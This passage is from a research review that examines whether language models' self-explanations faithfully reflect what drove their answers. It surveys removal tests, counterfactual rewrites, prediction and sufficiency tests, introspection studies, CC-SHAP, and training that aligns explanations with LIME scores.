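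Large models can often give the same answer after a test removes words from the text. When Huang and colleagues deleted most of the praise from a review, ChatGPT's stated confidence barely changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed, or answer questions about a text that no longer contains the answer, because they can rely on what they learned in training.

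They concede that an unchanged answer can also count against the explanation. If a model says a word determined its answer, but removing that word doesn't change the answer, the model may have been wrong about its reasons.

If a model gives the same answer after a word is removed, an explanation that named that word could still be right, depending on how the model reached its original answer. Suppose a model reads a passage about France and says that the capital is Paris. If it would have said so without the passage, a self-explanation that points to a word in the passage is false and correctly fails the removal test. But suppose the model uses "greatest" to label the review "One of the greatest movies ever" positive. With that word masked, it might guess from "One of the" and "ever" that the missing word was a superlative, and still label the review positive. The explanation would then fail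 the test even though "greatest" contributed to the original label.

Allowing the answer "unknown" discourages guessing, but a model can still infer the missing word. Researchers can at least check first whether masking the whole text changes the label. If it doesn't, as with some of the biased models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested before fine-tuning, the test is of little use for judging any particular list of words.

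### Do removal tests suit self-explanations?

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the ways in which researchers test faithfulness. One is the linearity assumption, which treats each word's contribution as independent of the rest. The other two are:

- *The model assumption*: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- *The prediction assumption*: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.

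Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removal tests rest on all three assumptions and that none holds for language models and their self-explanations. The model assumption is hard to apply because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Tiny changes in spacing or punctuation can change an answer, so inputs that look alike to people may not be alike to the model. Models can also ignore the input, which undermines the linearity assumption. They conclude that existing removal tests are unsuitable for self-explanations.

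Some of Pawar and colleagues' results support the point about sensitivity. When they replaced a risky passage in a prompt with another from the same risk category, the model's risk score changed in about 31% of trials. Some of the new passages may have been more or less risky than the originals, but if a similar passage changes the score that often, a removal test needs to show a considerably larger effect.

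However, these problems affect attribution methods too. If a model's answers vary from run to run, so do its occlusion and LIME scores, and if a model ignores its input, every list of important words is misleading. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust removal tests on language models generally, and it doesn't favour self-explanations over attribution methods. Researchers can reduce the first two problems by repeating each call and by comparing removals with harmless edits, but it is harder to correct for a model that fills in the gaps. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves connect erasure only with the linearity assumption, which the words "moving" and "wonderful" violate because the effect of each depends on the other.

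*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency* (2023) argues that editing the input shows whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, but not how the model reached its answer. It also reports that several such tests gave widely different results on the same models and data.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Any explanation simplifies what the model does, so it will always be inaccurate for some inputs, and finding one such input proves little. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

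### Rewriting the input

If deleting words leaves unnatural text, one alternative is to have the model write a complete new text that it would label differently. Madsen and colleagues told Llama 2 to rewrite the negative review of the Ned Kelly film this way, with as few edits as possible. It replaced almost the whole text with praise, called the film "a must-see" and then labelled the new version positive. The explanation passed because the label flipped, but it doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

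Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can find the smallest change to an input that flips their answer. They used simple tables about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They collected a model's prediction for every combination of values, so they could look up the nearest combination with a different prediction.

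When asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, seven models succeeded 97% of the time on the income data, but their changes were usually much larger than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house in the table in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When asked for the smallest change, the models succeeded only 36% of the time on the income data, because they now changed too little. Across all models and tables, they found a smallest possible change only 15% of the time.

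These failures show that the models could not locate the point at which their own answers change. The models might still have named the right features, since a model can correctly identify a house's size as important without being able to give the square footage that would change its answer.

### Reasons that should be enough

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether the reasons in a free-text explanation are sufficient for the model's answer. The procedure has four steps:

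1. The model answers a question about an input and explains its answer.
2. The same model reads the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers the question for each new input.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one. If they differ, the explanation left out something that mattered.

In the second step, the model fills in whatever the explanation doesn't mention, using its own assumptions about what inputs look like. The researchers need this step because, as they prove, whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the set of inputs, unless the explanation alone determines the answer. For example, "the review says 'wonderful'" may be sufficient for sincere reviews but not for sarcastic ones.

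Even in this favourable setting, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better. Researchers can also plant a cue with a known effect, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it, but this reveals only failures that involve the planted cue. The sufficiency test isn't limited to planted cues, but it depends on the model writing realistic alternatives and can't show which word in an explanation mattered most.

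### Predicting what the model will do

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Mayne also co-led, reaches a more favourable conclusion with its prediction test. In the heart disease task, for example, a model decides whether a patient has the disease and explains its decision. Five other models then predict what it will decide about a second patient, once with the explanation and once without. The second patient comes from the same real dataset and differs in at most two features, so nobody has to delete anything. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

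gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation removes a fifth of their errors, a gain of 20%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models drew on some information about themselves, not just general knowledge of the task.

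But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2's answer in one case was to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a prediction test to compare self-explanations with an attribution method. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to its accuracy:

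| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution method's top word | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Attribution method's top sentence | 16.9 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |

Self-explanations written after the answer helped the predictor more than the attribution method did when the method's output was a single word, but less when it was a sentence. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference reflects how much information the predictor received. Even if the method correctly identifies a word that mattered for one question, that word may not help the predictor with the next.

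Much of the benefit from a model's written reasoning carried over to predicting other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini used it to predict Llama 3's own answers, and about 18 points on average when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other two models' answers. An explanation can therefore score well on a prediction test because it clarifies the passage, whether or not it reveals how the model used the passage.

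## Why do models and attribution methods pick different words?

The disagreement has four main possible explanations. The model may pick the words that a person would mark. Its scores may measure something different from what the attribution method measures. It may be unable to report what led to its label. Finally, the way researchers measure agreement may exaggerate the gap. More than one of these explanations may be true, and there is some evidence for each.

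### The words a person would mark

Randl and colleagues think that a model names the words a person would mark as important, so its list matches the gradients only when the obvious keyword ranks high in both. Their results fit this explanation, because the self-explanations correlated with each set of internal scores in much the same cases as the human rationales did. For example, AGrad scores correlated with both the self-explanations and the human rationales for Llama 3 on the food recalls, but with neither for the two Gemma models.

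To separate this from accurate reporting, researchers need models whose decisions depart from common sense. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained such models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They taught Qwen3 models to choose products for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to features such as noise and price. The researchers inferred from the choices how much weight a model gave each feature, then compared these weights with the ones it reported in a separate conversation.

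Before this training, all but the smallest model reported their weights more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. After training, even small models followed the random preferences well, but their reports no longer matched their choices. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the two became negative. Of the sizes tested, only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to match its choices again. We would expect this pattern if the reports had originally matched the choices only because both followed common sense.

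But models don't always name the words a person would. Llama 3, for example, left out the two numbers that annotators had marked in the sentences about children playing soccer. Explanations can also become more human-like without becoming less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, larger models' counterfactual rewrites were more human-like and more faithful, although prompts that used rationales to guide the rewriting made the rewrites more human-like but less faithful.

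### Two correct answers

A model asked for the most important words may list the evidence for its label, while occlusion measures how much the score changes when one word is removed. In the invented review with "moving", "wonderful" and "brisk", a model could reasonably list "wonderful" and "moving", since either is enough for a high score. Occlusion's top two are "brisk" and "wonderful", so the lists share only one word even though both are correct.

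Real texts often have no single decisive word. When Doi and colleagues masked the word with the highest occlusion score in short social media posts, about two-thirds of the labels stayed the same. With only two possible labels, masking any other single word should not have changed those labels either. A model asked which word decided the label of such a post has no good answer, even if several words support that label. The labels may have stayed the same because other words made the masked word redundant, but the models may also have guessed the masked word.

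If this were the main reason for the disagreement, self-explanations should match LIME and SHAP better than they match occlusion, because LIME and SHAP give credit to words that can replace each other. Huang and colleagues found that self-explanations disagreed strongly with both occlusion and LIME, although noise in LIME's scores may have hidden a difference between the two.

Another way to test this is to ask the model to predict the effect of deleting part of its input, which is what occlusion measures. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" at the end and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose the questions so that the answer would change in about half of them, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its self-explanations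 were therefore poor even when it was asked directly about a deletion.

### Can a model report what drove its answer?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model can't introspect, because it generates explanations by the same process as its predictions and has no access to information about that process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the opposing view, the privileged access hypothesis, as the claim that a model prompted in the right way can use information about its own computation that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

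Li and colleagues found evidence of privileged access after training. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how removing the hint would affect the original model's answer, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. The Qwen copy correctly predicted both the change and the resulting answer 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama and 9% for Qwen without training. An outside model could therefore achieve much of the improvement, but the copy was clearly better at explaining the model it came from.

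The best-known evidence on decision weights comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, whose method Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five features, including ceiling height. The researchers drew each feature's weight at random between −100 and 100 and never showed the weights to the models. After training, they estimated the weights each model was using from 50 new choices per character, and asked for its weights in separate conversations. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the weights in use:

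| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reports from the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after extra training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after extra training in reporting weights | 0.71 | 0.70 |

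The first row shows that common sense barely helped in guessing the random weights. The trained models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices either, because they gave each report in a new conversation. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

The extra training used correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The test characters had different random weights, so memorising the training examples could not have improved the reports. The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can help predict preferences that a model already had.

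Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting, because training them to make certain choices may also have given them a tendency to describe those choices correctly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens. A model could store Macbeth's weights once and repeat them, since they are the same in every choice between condos, but it can't store in advance which word decided its judgment of a particular review. Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to the review case, because the effect of the hint varies from question to question.

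Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to detect their own internal states. In one, Llama 3.1 8B learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that received only the input did as well or better, so the task didn't require access to that activity. In another kind, models had to detect whether someone had directly altered their internal activity. Four open models often gave the same answer when the researchers had only used an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, which would require a model to represent its own states. Word scores can be accurate without such introspection, as long as they depend on what drove the label.

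Other results are mixed too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a model's judgements about grammar matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

Atkinson and colleagues' work suggests that one reason for the mixed results may be that a model can use information it can't yet report. Partway through training, their 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

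They then removed the trained changes from the network layer by layer. In the later version, the preferences depended on layers five or six earlier than before. The researchers suggest that the mechanisms that put information into words can use preferences only if the network stores them in early enough layers. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers. The model reported its preferences much better than when they also trained later layers.

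If the same thing happens when models classify reviews, a word could influence the label at a point in the network where the model can't use that influence in its explanation. The comparison is tentative because nobody has tested this for word scores and the random preferences came from special training.

### How much of the gap comes from measurement?

Rounding, ties and scores on template tokens or punctuation can all lower agreement between explanations that would otherwise match.

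Measurement can't easily explain every difference, though. On sentence pairs, gradient×input clearly beat the self-explanations of Fayyaz and colleagues' fine-tuned models in a removal test that ignored the order of the words. Lists that were too short may explain part of its lead.

If a model uses only three different scores for a review, researchers could measure the effect of rounding by rounding LIME's scores to three values and comparing them with the original LIME scores. Any disagreement would come from rounding and ties, since both sets of scores come from the same explanation. The comparison would show how closely the model's scores could match LIME's at best.

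### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Researchers can avoid rounded scores by not asking the model for scores at all. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, let the model explain its answer in ordinary sentences and then compute which input words influenced those sentences. They compare the result with the words that influenced the answer. Their measure, *CC-SHAP*, works as follows:

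1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, using the probability of the answer as f(x).
2. Convert the values into shares by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute values, r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|.
3. Compute such shares for every token in the explanation, and average them for each input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's shares. The result is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites.

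In the invented review with only "moving" and "wonderful", the Shapley values of 0.21 and 0.23 give shares of 0.48 and 0.52. If the model explains its label in a sentence, and the shares for that sentence are 0.10 for "moving" and 0.90 for "wonderful", CC-SHAP is 0.81, because both words supported both outputs but in different proportions.

CC-SHAP tests only whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same words, not whether the explanation's claims are true. If a model writes that "wonderful" played no part in its decision, the word "wonderful" in the review probably had a strong influence on that sentence. If the word also strongly influenced the answer, the explanation is false but could still get a high score. A word list, by contrast, makes a claim about which words mattered that researchers can test.

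Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call it a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They argue that similar contributions are necessary for a faithful explanation but don't guarantee one, because the network could compute the answer and the explanation in different ways. On 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the average scores of 11 models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Versions trained for chat often scored higher than the base models, as with Mistral, whose score rose from −0.08 to 0.18.

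### Training the two to match

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so Admoni and colleagues used LIME to apply the same idea on a much larger scale. Their dataset has over 85,000 answers that two Llama models gave to multiple-choice questions, with about 428,000 explanations. For each answer and each explanation, they used 500 altered copies of the prompt to compute LIME scores for the input tokens. They used Spearman's ρ to measure how well the scores for an answer matched the scores for its explanation.

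Before training, the average ρ was only 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model and the questions. Rounding by the model can't explain these low values, because LIME produced both sets of scores, and the researchers had left out template tokens. With integrated gradients, the averages were 0.39 to 0.46, so how consistent the same models appeared depended heavily on the attribution method. The ρ values were not consistently higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

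To improve the match, Admoni and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one output more likely relative to another. Of the model's five explanations for each answer, the one whose LIME scores best matched the answer's scores became the preferred example, and the worst match became the rejected one. The table shows the average ρ for commonsense questions (ECQA) and school science questions (ARC-Easy):

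| Model and questions | Before training | Trained model explains the original model's answers | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

The gains are small, and accuracy hardly changed. Some of the paper's percentages make the gains look larger. For example, the reported 92.6% improvement in the worst explanations on ARC-Easy is a rise from −0.019 to 0.018. In a smaller check on Qwen 2.5 7B, the worst explanations barely improved and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

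For the larger Llama model, almost all of the gain remained when the trained model explained the original model's answers. For the smaller one, most of the gain appeared only when the trained model explained its own answers, so training may have changed how the smaller model reached its answers as well as how it explained them.

The rejected explanations were essential. When the researchers trained the larger model on only the best explanations for ECQA, its average fell from 0.182 to 0.107.

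The improvement carried over to new questions but not to other attribution methods. Models trained on one set of questions and tested on two others gained 0.015 to 0.026 when they gave both an answer and an explanation. For models trained with integrated gradients and tested with LIME, the average changed by no more than 0.005.

### More faithful, or better at matching LIME?

Admoni and colleagues argue that the training did not just exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity also rose even though they had trained only for rank correlation. But both measures use the same LIME scores, so this doesn't show that the improvement goes beyond LIME. The lack of transfer to other methods doesn't show that the training only exploited quirks, either. LIME and integrated gradients measure different things, so an explanation could become more faithful in LIME's sense without scoring better on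 integrated gradients.

Doi and colleagues trained models to name occlusion's top word and checked whether they had simply learned a fixed vocabulary. After training on sentiment, the larger model often named words such as "not" and "hate" in its successful explanations. On news topics, which it had not seen in this training, it named words such as "Iraq" and "Stocks". The model's score on the masking test rose by 4 percentage points on news and by 7 on sentence pairs. It had therefore learned more than a list of emotional words, but it could still have learned a general rule for which words occlusion tends to favour.

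A model trained to reproduce its own LIME scores perfectly would still be only as faithful as LIME. Those scores depend partly on how much weight the researcher gives the altered copies of the text, so the model would learn that choice along with anything it learned about itself.

A useful control for Li and colleagues' experiment would be to train a second model to predict the first model's LIME scores. If both models predicted the scores equally well on new texts, the training probably taught them which words LIME usually picks. If the first model did better, that would suggest it was using information about itself.

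Another check could use random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues did. After training a model to give LIME-like scores, researchers could train it to label any review that mentions "Tuesday" as negative, without showing it any new explanations. If the model then gave "Tuesday" a high score, its explanations would have changed with its behaviour. If it had learned only which words usually get high LIME scores, it would probably keep naming adjectives.
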